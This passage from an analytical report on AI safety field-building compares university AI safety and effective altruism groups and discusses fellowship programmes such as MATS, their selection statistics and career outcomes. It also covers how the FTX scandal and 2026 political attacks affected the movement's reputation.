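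Another problem with counting olympiad winners is that students that good at mathematics and computing were likely to encounter advanced AI by 2023 anyway, and some would have heard about its dangers without a club. Jeyapragasan similarly suggested that outreach in general might be worth much less now that the subject was in the news.

### What EA groups offer

*Why EA Community building*, from the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues for continuing to run EA groups. Its author also supports AI safety groups, for much the same reasons as Zabel, but EA groups have the longer record. In the funder's 2020 survey, 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. This is good evidence that EA groups can work, but not that they work better than AI safety groups, because respondents had hardly any AI safety groups to mention.

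The author also argues that the question "how do I do the most good?" attracts talented people who would not come to a talk about neural networks. Some organisers are much better suited to running one kind of group than the other, and if all the best ones chose AI safety, the EA groups might disappear. The author would like people with EA values to be among those making decisions when AI becomes very powerful, and a network of such people to exist in case the danger turns out to lie elsewhere. One commenter disliked the implication that EA groups deserve support mainly as a source of AI safety workers, and asked why anyone would then keep funding EA in general.

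A more specific worry is that AI safety groups teach the conclusion better than the argument. Jeyapragasan admitted that these groups had emphasised careful reasoning less than EA groups had, and that stressing it felt slightly unnatural. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) describes how this happens. ("Epistemics" is the movement's word for how well people form their beliefs.) Many organisers are convinced that AI is dangerous without being experts in it. They may quote a survey in which researchers give some chance of catastrophe, but leave out how widely those researchers disagree. Participants skim the reading, defer to the facilitator and go home believing the conclusion, even if they noticed they were confused.

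It proposes simple remedies, such as asking a participant to summarise the argument at the start, inviting people to disagree, and doing the reading during the meeting. The Harvard and MIT groups already did their reading in meetings, and when organisers from various groups voted on the idea in 2024, nine were in favour and two against.

EA groups don't clearly do better, even though they are supposed to specialise in comparing causes. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) is by a former president of Columbia University's EA group, who had come home from a retreat believing in longtermism and AI safety after hearing almost everyone there call AI the most important cause. The former president took months to notice how little thought had gone into these beliefs. Later, as a facilitator, the same person asked five students at the end of an introductory course what the world's most pressing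 problem was. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. The facilitator steered the students who chose the movement's less conventional causes towards conferences and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the others.

So the EA course did include a comparison of causes, but participants were rewarded for reaching one particular answer. An AI safety group is at least open about having already chosen AI, so members who never compare it with malaria or nuclear war are less likely to think they have.

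### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill's comment on the Columbia post contains the best-known proposal for separating AI safety from effective altruism. He wrote that AI safety was now big enough, and getting enough attention, that "it should have its own movement, separate from EA". Tom Barnes linked to the comment in September 2023 in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, where a commenter copied out much of it.

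MacAskill's main reason was to protect EA. A local group that wants to show results can count new AI safety researchers more easily than it can count people who have thought hard about the world's problems and reached their own conclusions. Global health and animal welfare both had movements of their own before EA took them up, whereas AI safety had largely grown up inside EA and in neighbouring communities. If AI safety had its own groups and institutions, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and offering several possible answers. He feared that otherwise AI safety would "end up eating EA". Although he wanted far more resources for AI safety, he thought this would be a major loss, because AI progress might slow, the problem might stop being neglected, or the case for working on it might turn out to be wrong.

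People in the Barnes discussion already saw some of this happening. Nick Laing, who works on global health, had asked the organisers of an EA conference in Boston whether it was worth attending, and learned that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health and development. Another commenter worried that people struggling to find jobs would switch to AI for the funding, without being convinced by the arguments.

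The main objection came from people who had reached AI safety through EA's own reasoning. One of them replied to MacAskill that it made no sense to push such people out of the movement for following its principles, and that EA should invest more in teaching its basic ideas. This doesn't seem to conflict with most of what MacAskill wanted, since someone can belong to both movements and a student who discovers AI safety through EA can still join an AI safety group. It's harder to say whether students will keep coming to EA groups once their campus has a more popular AI safety club.

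Two years later, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. The separate institutions he had asked for existed by then, but EA still seemed to him intellectually adrift. He now wanted EA, as well as AI safety groups, to take up neglected questions about a world with very advanced AI, such as how to prevent people from using AI to seize power and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration.

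### Between the two kinds of group

An organiser can choose something in between. At Columbia, AI was one topic in the EA group's introductory course, after charity, animals and longtermism. An EA group can go further and offer a specialised AI course to those who want one, as many did on the older route. An organiser can also run a group about existential risk in general, which can cover engineered pandemics as well as AI, like the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative that Jeyapragasan once ran. At some universities the EA group and the AI safety group share organisers and occasionally hold joint events, while at others the two have little to do with each other.

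Many organisers prefer to keep some distance from EA. In the 2024 vote, nine disagreed that it was fine to hold socials jointly with the campus EA club, and three or four agreed. The organisers all favoured working with a general AI club, and nearly all favoured working with an AI ethics club. In discussion, they were less sure about actively avoiding EA. Some feared that the EA connection would put off students who were curious about AI, while others valued the motivation that came from EA, especially where the same people ran both groups.

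In Jeyapragasan's version, members can join out of curiosity or fear, but the organisers should care a good deal about reducing existential risk or improving the long-term future, because otherwise the group is unlikely to keep the right priorities. Such a group expects its organisers to hold the philosophy that used to be part of the introductory course.

Groups can also drift the other way, towards present harms. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes one that Lucy and Josh founded at the University of British Columbia in 2024. They defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes, though they wanted to emphasise catastrophic risks. About 50 people took part in the first year's programmes, but members who worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered, and most of the others wanted to talk more about present-day harms.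 The founders advise new groups to start small and establish the focus on large-scale risks before expanding. A broad invitation can still bring in someone useful. An organiser in Buenos Aires described a physics professor who came to learn how to reduce bias in research, found that AI safety was a much bigger subject, and kept attending.

### Kairos and the spread of groups

Funding for AI safety groups has also separated from funding for EA groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety ones to Kairos, a field-building organisation founded the year before. It had already handed its EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

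Kairos supports student organisers through a programme called Pathfinder. Each group gets $500 at first, then more under a budget that the students draw up with a mentor (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). The mentors are experienced organisers who hold regular calls with the students. Only groups focused on AI safety or policy can apply. According to Kairos, there were 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025.

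Kairos (2026) has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, to spend over two years. Pathfinder now supports more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 at the start, and Kairos plans to pay regional organisers who would each look after several groups. Pathfinder will get only part of the money, because Kairos also runs SPAR, workshops and a residency for people who want to manage projects, and is starting an incubator for new organisations. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and aims to have 18 by the end of the year.

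The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, found in 2026 that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. It is looking for students to start groups at universities such as Duke, Ohio State, Howard and Spelman, and may lend them experienced organisers to do some of the early work. The new groups will begin with far less money and fewer researchers nearby than the ones at Harvard and MIT, so the early results from those two are a poor guide to what the new groups will achieve.

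However, the break with EA is not complete. The founders of the British Columbia group recruited partly through the university's EA club. The opportunities board on EA's main website advertises the Pathfinder Fellowship and lists increased engagement with EA as one way the fellowship can lead to impact.

### Where members end up

MIT AI Alignment says its members and alumni have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among other places, but doesn't say how many went to each. Kairos used an AI agent to search for everyone who had been through its programmes, then checked by hand whether they had full-time jobs at organisations it considered serious about AI safety or policy. It found about 80 who did, which it calls a conservative figure, and believes a large fraction of them got those jobs mainly because of Kairos.

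That belief rests partly on surveys before and after the programmes, and partly on many of the 80 not having dealt with any other AI safety programme. The total also includes people from SPAR, which expects to take well over 500 participants in its latest round. Kairos gives no separate figure for student groups and doesn't say how many people it searched for, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 80. It also doesn't report how many went into capabilities work.

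In the academic year 2025–26, Georgia Tech's group received 359 applications for its introductory courses and accepted 169 people. Over about the same period, more than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs, roughly one for every eleven people accepted. This is a rough estimate, because some of those members had probably joined earlier, several of the positions were temporary training fellowships, and the organisers call it an outlier year.

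At British Columbia, Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group contributed to at least some of those decisions. They also have the only direct measurement of whether a course changed anyone's plans. Participants in the technical course rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 after the first session and 3.69 after the last, and the median stayed at 3.5. This small rise may only reflect who answered, because 22 people responded the first time and 16 the second. If the six who didn't respond again had an average of about 2.7 the first time, their absence would explain the whole rise.

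Josh had expected much more because he thought students give so little thought to their careers that a strong argument would move many of them. Persuading them may take longer than seven sessions. In the discussion of *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025), a contributor who praised the University of Chicago's group estimated that a first-year student with no research experience still needs at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research. Kairos now estimates that it takes five to nine months to get from its programmes to useful work, but only for the most promising people, who in Pathfinder are roughly the top 30% of student organisers.

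Georgia Tech's organisers noticed that almost everyone in their group who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. They now spend less time trying to persuade the rest and more on one-to-one conversations with the few who are already keen. One of those few went to dinner with an organiser, was helping to run the group within a week or so, and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. If this pattern holds elsewhere, student groups mainly find students who were already inclined towards the work and get them into it sooner.

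## Courses and fellowships open to anyone

People who have no student group nearby, or who left university years ago, can start with a free online course. BlueDot Impact has trained 12,000 people, and most begin with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Participants read and write for three hours for each of five units, then join a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about eight others. They can finish in five days or five weeks. BlueDot tells applicants "We don't care about your CV", and recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers.

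The course concentrates on large-scale dangers. Its unit on harm covers loss of control over AI, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and an earlier unit discusses the Hugging Face incident. In *Frontier AI Governance*, BlueDot Impact responds to a question about whether its companion course on governance covers AI ethics by saying that the course focuses on the most advanced AI and AGI. To show that the subject matters, BlueDot quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, the European Commission's president Ursula von der Leyen and the White House adviser David Sacks, where a student on the older route would have read MacAskill or Ord.

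BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. If that applied to all 12,000 people, it would mean 3,000 new recruits, yet BlueDot also says only a few thousand people worldwide are working to make AI go well. So either the 25% covers only some graduates, or "impactful" includes many jobs outside AI safety. BlueDot designed the course partly for people already heading into safety or governance roles, and some of them would have found these jobs anyway.

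### From a course to a paid place

The next step for most technical people is a bootcamp or a part-time project. ARENA runs four to five weeks of machine-learning training in London and publishes its whole curriculum for those who don't get a place. According to ARENA, its alumni have gone on to fellowships such as MATS and to engineering jobs at UK AISI and METR. ML4Good runs similar bootcamps, and its founder says about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni work in the field. SPAR can take about three times as many people as MATS because its projects are part-time and it pays no stipend.

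Full-time fellowships are much harder to get into. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites acceptance rates of about 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for the part-time remote ones. Anthropic's own fellowship takes about 1.6%. The main programmes compared like this in late 2026:

| Programme | Length and place | Pay or costs covered | Who can apply |
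|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, AGI Strategy | 25 hours, online | Free | People from any background |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, London | Travel, accommodation and meals | People who know Python and some university mathematics |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge (UK) | Stipend, meals, transport | People at any career stage with technical or other relevant expertise |
| MATS | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $19,200, housing, meals | People with research ability who already know the main AI risks |
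| Astra | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | People moving into AI safety, with or without experience in it |

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs fellowships in London and Washington for people interested in policy. For summer 2027, it also has a London track for people in communications, operations or programme management, who might never have thought of applying for a research fellowship.

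These programmes do care about motives. MATS says its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and that it wants people committed to this and "not just a general career in AI". But it doesn't mention effective altruism or future generations when describing whom it wants. Some programmes also expect applicants to know the field's vocabulary. Sydney AI Safety accepts people who have never taken an AI safety course, and says one of its best fellows hadn't, but it expects them to understand ideas such as reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

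So applicants have to take the danger seriously but don't have to be longtermists, much as Nanda recommended in 2022. These programs would offer little to someone who cares only about present harms, such as biased hiring software.

Pay also affects who can apply. MATS reports that 30% of alumni who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. This probably overstates how many people would come unpaid, because alumni already knew what the fellowship had done for them, and the survey missed people who didn't take part because they needed more money than MATS offered.

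### How MATS widened its search

MATS began much closer to EA. It described its winter 2022 programme as a joint project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. The initials then stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. MATS has since become an independent charity, and its name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, which would fit better on a security engineer's CV.

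In 2023 MATS deliberately recruited from a small circle. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) replied to critics who thought AI safety was recruiting too quickly and might train people to build more capable AI. He wrote that MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and on job boards run by 80,000 Hours and by the online course that became BlueDot's. MATS required applicants to know the material from that course. It also paid less than an industry internship, which Kidd considered a useful barrier because it put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI.

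In the discussion that followed, Kidd said that MATS wanted more senior researchers but was relying on the AI safety community to reach them, which didn't seem to be working.

By 2026 MATS was advertising well outside effective altruist and longtermist circles. *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) went out on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, and MATS advertised an earlier round on Corpora, a list for people who study language using large collections of text. MATS also sponsored NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It still posts its calls for applicants on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* appeared on EA's opportunities board.

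Most of the rise in applications to MATS came before its new advertising. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Kidd said that MATS had only just started marketing. Applications had already been growing by 40 to 70% a year, while the field grew by about 25%. News about AI, high salaries at AI companies and the success of earlier fellows are more likely than advertising to explain the growth up to that point.

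MATS has also lowered some of its barriers to entry. MATS (2026) shortened the first application for summer 2026, so that most people needed only one or two hours. It now invites technical researchers with no machine learning experience, as well as policy professionals who know about national security or US–China relations. Kidd still recommends an introductory course, but more to help fellows choose a good project than to help them get in.

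The fellows haven't become uniformly more senior. In 2023, about 10% were undergraduates, and the typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student. By January 2026, 20% had no bachelor's degree and 15% had a doctorate. The median age was 27, though one recent fellow was roughly in their late fifties.

### What a low acceptance rate says about quality

In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 126 offers to 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, a slightly higher rate of 5.7%.

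Language models did much of the early screening that year, rejecting about 200 applicants who clearly fell short and then scoring the rest on research, technical and interpersonal skills. A separate question tested how applicants ranked the risks from AI. Mentors reviewed the 804 people who got through and ranked 189 they would take.

A falling acceptance rate shows that more people are applying for each place, but it doesn't show that the people admitted are better. Suppose 300 people apply for 100 places, and 100 of them are excellent. If another 2,000 weak applicants join them, the acceptance rate falls from 33% to about 4%, but a perfect selection process would still choose the same 100 people. An imperfect process would probably choose a worse group, because it would have many more chances to admit someone weak.

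Some of the growth in applicant numbers also comes from counting the same people more than once. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Trying again therefore seems worthwhile, although the weakest applicants may have given up. People can also apply to several fellowships at once, which lowers the acceptance rate at each one without reducing the number who get a place somewhere.

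Mentors' ratings of their fellows are the best available evidence on quality. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for four successive groups. The latest group did best, with 40% of fellows scoring at least 8, but MATS sees no clear improvement and suspects that the pool of applicants limits quality more than the selection method does. The ratings go back only to about 2024, so they don't cover most of the fall from 33%. Mentors also choose their own fellows, and different mentors may have different standards.

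MATS earlier defended its selection by saying that mentor ratings and coding-test scores had both risen consistently. Its later analysis gives this defence little support. Ratings were roughly flat, and MATS (2026) found in three separate groups that the coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Higher scores on such a test are therefore weak evidence of better researchers, though coding ability may still matter, since people with very low scores mostly weren't admitted and so were never rated.

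One critic thought the falling rate fitted a more worrying explanation, that MATS was attracting more people who wanted prestigious, well-paid work in machine learning and had learned how to look like good applicants. A growing supply of people worried about AI would also produce more applications, so we can't tell from the rate which explanation is right.

Selection also involves a lot of luck. Information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the group. Many people MATS rejects would probably have done as well as some it accepts, and MATS says it regularly accepts people who have applied many times.

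### Who moves between fellowships

If newcomers usually climbed from one AI safety programme to the next, most fellows at the advanced programmes would already have done an earlier fellowship. Christopher Clay checked this during a summer research project by going through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship before the one he was looking at, and 11.1% did another one afterwards. These are the five largest programmes in his data:

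| Programme | Fellows | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship first, and ERA fellows were more likely to do one next, which suggests that some people use ERA as a step towards something else. Thirteen people had links to both GovAI and ERA, and thirteen to both MATS and SPAR. Of these five programmes, Talos, which works on European AI policy, overlapped most with other programmes, and 32.3% of its fellows had done at least one other. These numbers are small, though, and ERA's 20.2% is only 17 people.

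Clay was surprised by how few fellows had done a fellowship before, and concluded that these programmes mostly take people from outside the usual series of fellowships. This seems right, since seven in eight had no earlier fellowship on record, but they could still have come from EA or AI safety. Someone who had spent three years in Oxford's EA group, taken a BlueDot course and talked to 80,000 Hours could count as having done no earlier fellowship. In 2023 Kidd reported that MATS fellows generally came from AI safety and EA communities, and many of them would look like outsiders in Clay's data.

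Early fellows had few other programmes to attend beforehand, current fellows haven't yet had time to do another, and people may leave short programmes off their profiles. All of this would make both percentages too low. Clay was surprised that over a tenth of fellows needed another programme after one meant to lead straight to a job, but a commenter pointed out that some people may take six months to change careers rather than three.

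### From a fellowship to a job

Fellowships help people get jobs partly because they give employers several months of evidence about each fellow. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hired only people who needed little help. They relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from a researcher they trusted. They gave much less weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

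When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that alumni who were doing well were more likely to answer, but the answers fit what the employers said. ARENA's free materials can teach someone from outside the field to run experiments, but they don't provide a reference.

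After the first 12 weeks, about three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of at least six months, which gives them time to finish a paper and look for work. MATS says 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, including on safety teams at the companies building the most capable AI.

MATS began running three rounds a year in 2026, but a fellowship of about 120 people can still take only a small fraction of those who finish introductory courses. Kidd estimated from memory that BlueDot's applications were growing about 370% a year, and thought this couldn't continue. The courses can add video calls fairly easily, but a fellowship needs more mentors to grow, and employers say they are short of the same researchers who could be mentors.

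### Routes for experienced professionals

80,000 Hours has also moved towards AI. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it says it is "focusing harder on making AGI go well" and that it remained one of the main ways people enter the EA community. So a software engineer who has never heard of EA may go to 80,000 Hours for advice about AI safety and become involved in EA. MATS recommends 80,000 Hours' career guide, podcast and job board to applicants.

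Other organisations cater to mid-career people. Successif advises professionals who want to move into AI risk work, and SteadFast coaches experienced people through a career change. BlueDot gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field. Larkin also lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy, and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

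The best-paid option for independent researchers is probably the MATS Residency, which lasts six to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. It takes up to 30 people a year. MATS says it judges applicants on the quality of their work rather than their job titles, but applicants need their own research agenda, which rules out most people new to the subject.

Experienced people often find the move into AI safety harder than this range of programmes suggests. One study interviewed 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or recruited for it. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government, technology and healthcare. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

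One of them went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Others received no useful explanation when an organisation rejected them. Seven came to feel they couldn't keep trying. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five had started their own projects after failing to get in by the usual routes.

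Some of the difficulty came from hiring questions about values. The questions that five of the people on the hiring side described tended to reward attending the right events, joining known programmes and using the right vocabulary. A lawyer or civil servant who cares a great deal about catastrophic risk may still do badly on them. After reading the interviews, someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people in AI safety had said former government employees were too rigid for the work.

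The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about problems with recruitment, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. They also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. Employers had problems too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and recruiters met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials.

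The employers MATS interviewed wanted senior people, mostly researchers who could already choose good AI safety projects and supervise others. Twenty years in government or product management doesn't teach those skills, although it may be what a policy organisation needs. Several interviewees said that technically strong applicants for governance jobs often don't know how government works, and suggested placing them in congressional offices to learn.

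## Whether separation from effective altruism protects AI safety's reputation

Organisers of AI safety programmes that leave out effective altruism (EA) also hope to avoid blame for problems within EA, a concern that became much more pressing after FTX collapsed. But a scandal in one movement can damage another's reputation in several ways, and using a different name prevents only one of them.

| Link | How trouble spreads | Does a new name cut it? | Does a separate group cut it? |
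|---|---|---|---|
| Name | People hear "effective altruism" and think of FTX | Yes | Yes |
| Money | A donor fails or is disgraced, and everyone it funded suffers | No | Only if the group finds other donors |
| People | Organisers, staff or advisers have a past in EA | No | Partly, as newcomers replace them |
| Ideas | Critics attack the claim that AI could cause human extinction | No | No |

The first damage from FTX's collapse in November 2022 was financial, and a different name would not have protected an AI safety project that relied on the FTX Future Fund. A new name helps most with people who don't know where the field came from. A student who sees a poster for an AI safety reading group has no reason to think of Sam Bankman-Fried, but a reporter who looks up who funds the group might.

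Of AI safety's links to effective altruism, shared ideas are the hardest to remove. The present-generation pitch leaves out the far future but keeps the claim about extinction, which many critics object to. The current-harm pitch leaves out both, but it recruits people for different work.

### How many people connected EA with FTX

A survey for Rethink Priorities between November 2022 and February 2023 found 233 university students who had heard of EA, according to *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 forum post that brings together several surveys. Only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant and where they had first heard of it. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10.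 Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect so far.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run student groups of both kinds, had the same impression. Jeyapragasan wrote in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that the scandals had affected top students' view of EA much less than expected, and that most students took FTX as a sign that cryptocurrency was crazy or fake. The post also cites a Rethink Priorities finding that only 20% of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX. Both this figure and the 5.6% can be right, because someone can know about FTX without mentioning it to an interviewer.

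That difference is also the main weakness of the student survey. A student who had heard about EA from a friend in 2021 and come to dislike it because of FTX could have answered both questions truthfully without mentioning the scandal. One commenter suggested asking people directly whether they had any concerns about EA. The interviews also ended months before Bankman-Fried's trial put the story back in the news.

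People inside the movement reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that members' satisfaction with EA had fallen by December 2022 and about half had new concerns about its leaders, central organisations or norms. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. About 38% said they were less likely to associate with EA. Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to charity, received about 70% fewer new pledges in 2023 than in 2022.

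So the FTX scandal may have affected recruiting more through its effect on recruiters than on students. An organiser who no longer wants to be associated with EA has a reason to start an AI safety group instead of an EA group, even if nobody else on campus has thought much about FTX.

Donors also distinguished EA from the causes it supports. Fundraisers for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its sister projects said that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding EA community-building, while a few others were giving more to fill the gap. Fundraising for particular causes had probably hardly suffered, according to the post. This evidence is anecdotal, but it somewhat supports the idea that an AI safety group can keep donors whom an EA group would lose.

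### What newer surveys found

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After reading people's explanations of effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2% knew what it was. Longtermism was less familiar than the invented phrase, with 5% claiming to know it.

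Among people who knew EA, 65 to 70% liked it and 20 to 28% disliked it. The previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, had found that 51% of those with the clearest knowledge liked it and 38% disliked it, but Rethink Priorities doesn't consider the change reliable. The one or two percent of 5,600 respondents who knew EA amount to only about 55 to 110 people.

The FTX scandal still seemed to lower opinions of EA among people who knew about it. People with a clear idea of EA rated it 4.4 on average if they had also heard of FTX and 5.6 if they hadn't. FTX might not explain the whole gap, since people who follow financial news could have other reasons to dislike EA. The share of adults who knew of FTX also fell, from 19% in 2024 to 16% in 2025.

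These figures allow a rough estimate of how many students the EA name puts off. If one student in ten at a leading university knows what EA is, which is well above the national rate, and a quarter of those dislike it, then putting EA's name on the poster would repel about 2.5% of students. Even four times that share would explain very little of the fivefold difference in applications at MIT. Most of that difference must have another cause, probably that far more students want to learn about AI than about how to do the most good.

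The estimate is less reassuring about the people AI safety most wants to hire, because machine-learning researchers, professors and technology workers in San Francisco are much more likely to have heard of both EA and FTX. A commenter on the 2023 post asked whether anyone had surveyed these groups and was told that nobody seemed to be planning to. The post also repeats claims that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but adds that EA members who work in policy may overestimate how much others care.

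Views of EA also differ by party. When Rethink Priorities described EA to people who had never heard of it, 67% of Democrats responded favourably but only 50% of Republicans did, and Republican support had dropped since the year before. The description listed AI among EA's causes. The EA label was therefore riskier for a fellow hoping to work for a Republican member of Congress, even before the White House took an interest in it.

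### Reporters and scholars trace the links

By 2023, journalists were treating some groups as EA projects even though the groups did not use EA's name. That July, The Washington Post reported on students at Stanford and other elite universities who were organising around the danger of AI, and described them as recruits to a movement with billionaire backers. In October, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

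In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of an alignment researcher to its new AI Safety Institute. They objected partly because they feared that the researcher's ties to EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government still made the appointment the following month. So a researcher's past in EA can provoke opposition even in a job unconnected to the movement.

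Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors argued in the journal First Monday in 2024 that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single AI safety community. In their account, the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions both bring in new people and shape what members count as knowledge, and members carry those views into companies, universities and government. If this is right, a student can absorb much of EA's outlook from an AI safety course that never mentions EA.

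*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects complaints about the alignment community from researchers who study AI's present social harms. These critics say the community recruits students very effectively, places allies in influential positions and draws money away from people whom AI is already harming. They also say its members come mostly from elite universities and similar backgrounds, which makes them poor judges of what matters to everyone else.

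Forming a separate AI safety group does little to address that last complaint. A club that advertises in advanced mathematics classes at MIT may well have a narrower membership than an EA group open to anyone. BlueDot's more open courses address the complaint better.

Bristow and colleagues regard the two hostile camps as caricatures. Many people share concerns with both, and researchers on each side want companies to face more accountability. They also report the reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile regardless of what else the people who first worried about it believe. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an argument because of who made it, but it is less helpful to a recruit who wants to know how those people choose whom to fund.

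### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking EA by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks accused organisations with EA ties of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Gold described this in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) as a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

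A week later a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that its author accused EA of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". The memo described Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the movement's founders. It also cited his family connections. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to the former head of a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

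The attack came even though Anthropic had been distancing itself from effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei had said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and Dario Amodei had told interviewers that he wasn't a member of the movement.

*The Stanford Review*, a student paper, applied the same method to smaller organisations. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) examined two nonprofits that had supported an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Neither has EA in its name. Wang connected one, Guidelight AI Standards, to EA through a leader who had opened an EA Forum account in 2015, spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund.

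The last of these connections is weak. The Future Fund closed in November 2022, and the person worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025. Wang's article shows that the leader had a long association with EA, but that isn't evidence that EA coordinated the letter, let alone that the 1,300 people who signed it were acting for the movement. But for someone deciding whether to put their name to such a project, it may matter more that a hostile writer could find all this in public records ten years after the conference talk.

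Critics were still citing FTX nearly four years after its collapse. The conservative site HotAir ran a column titled *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026). The financial connection was real, as FTX had been a large early investor in Anthropic.

The administration would probably have attacked AI safety even if EA had never existed. It opposes new regulation, fears losing ground to China, and was responding to warnings from people who run AI companies. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. EA made the attack easier by giving the administration a strange-sounding opponent with a fraudster in its past, and complete separation would have removed that advantage.

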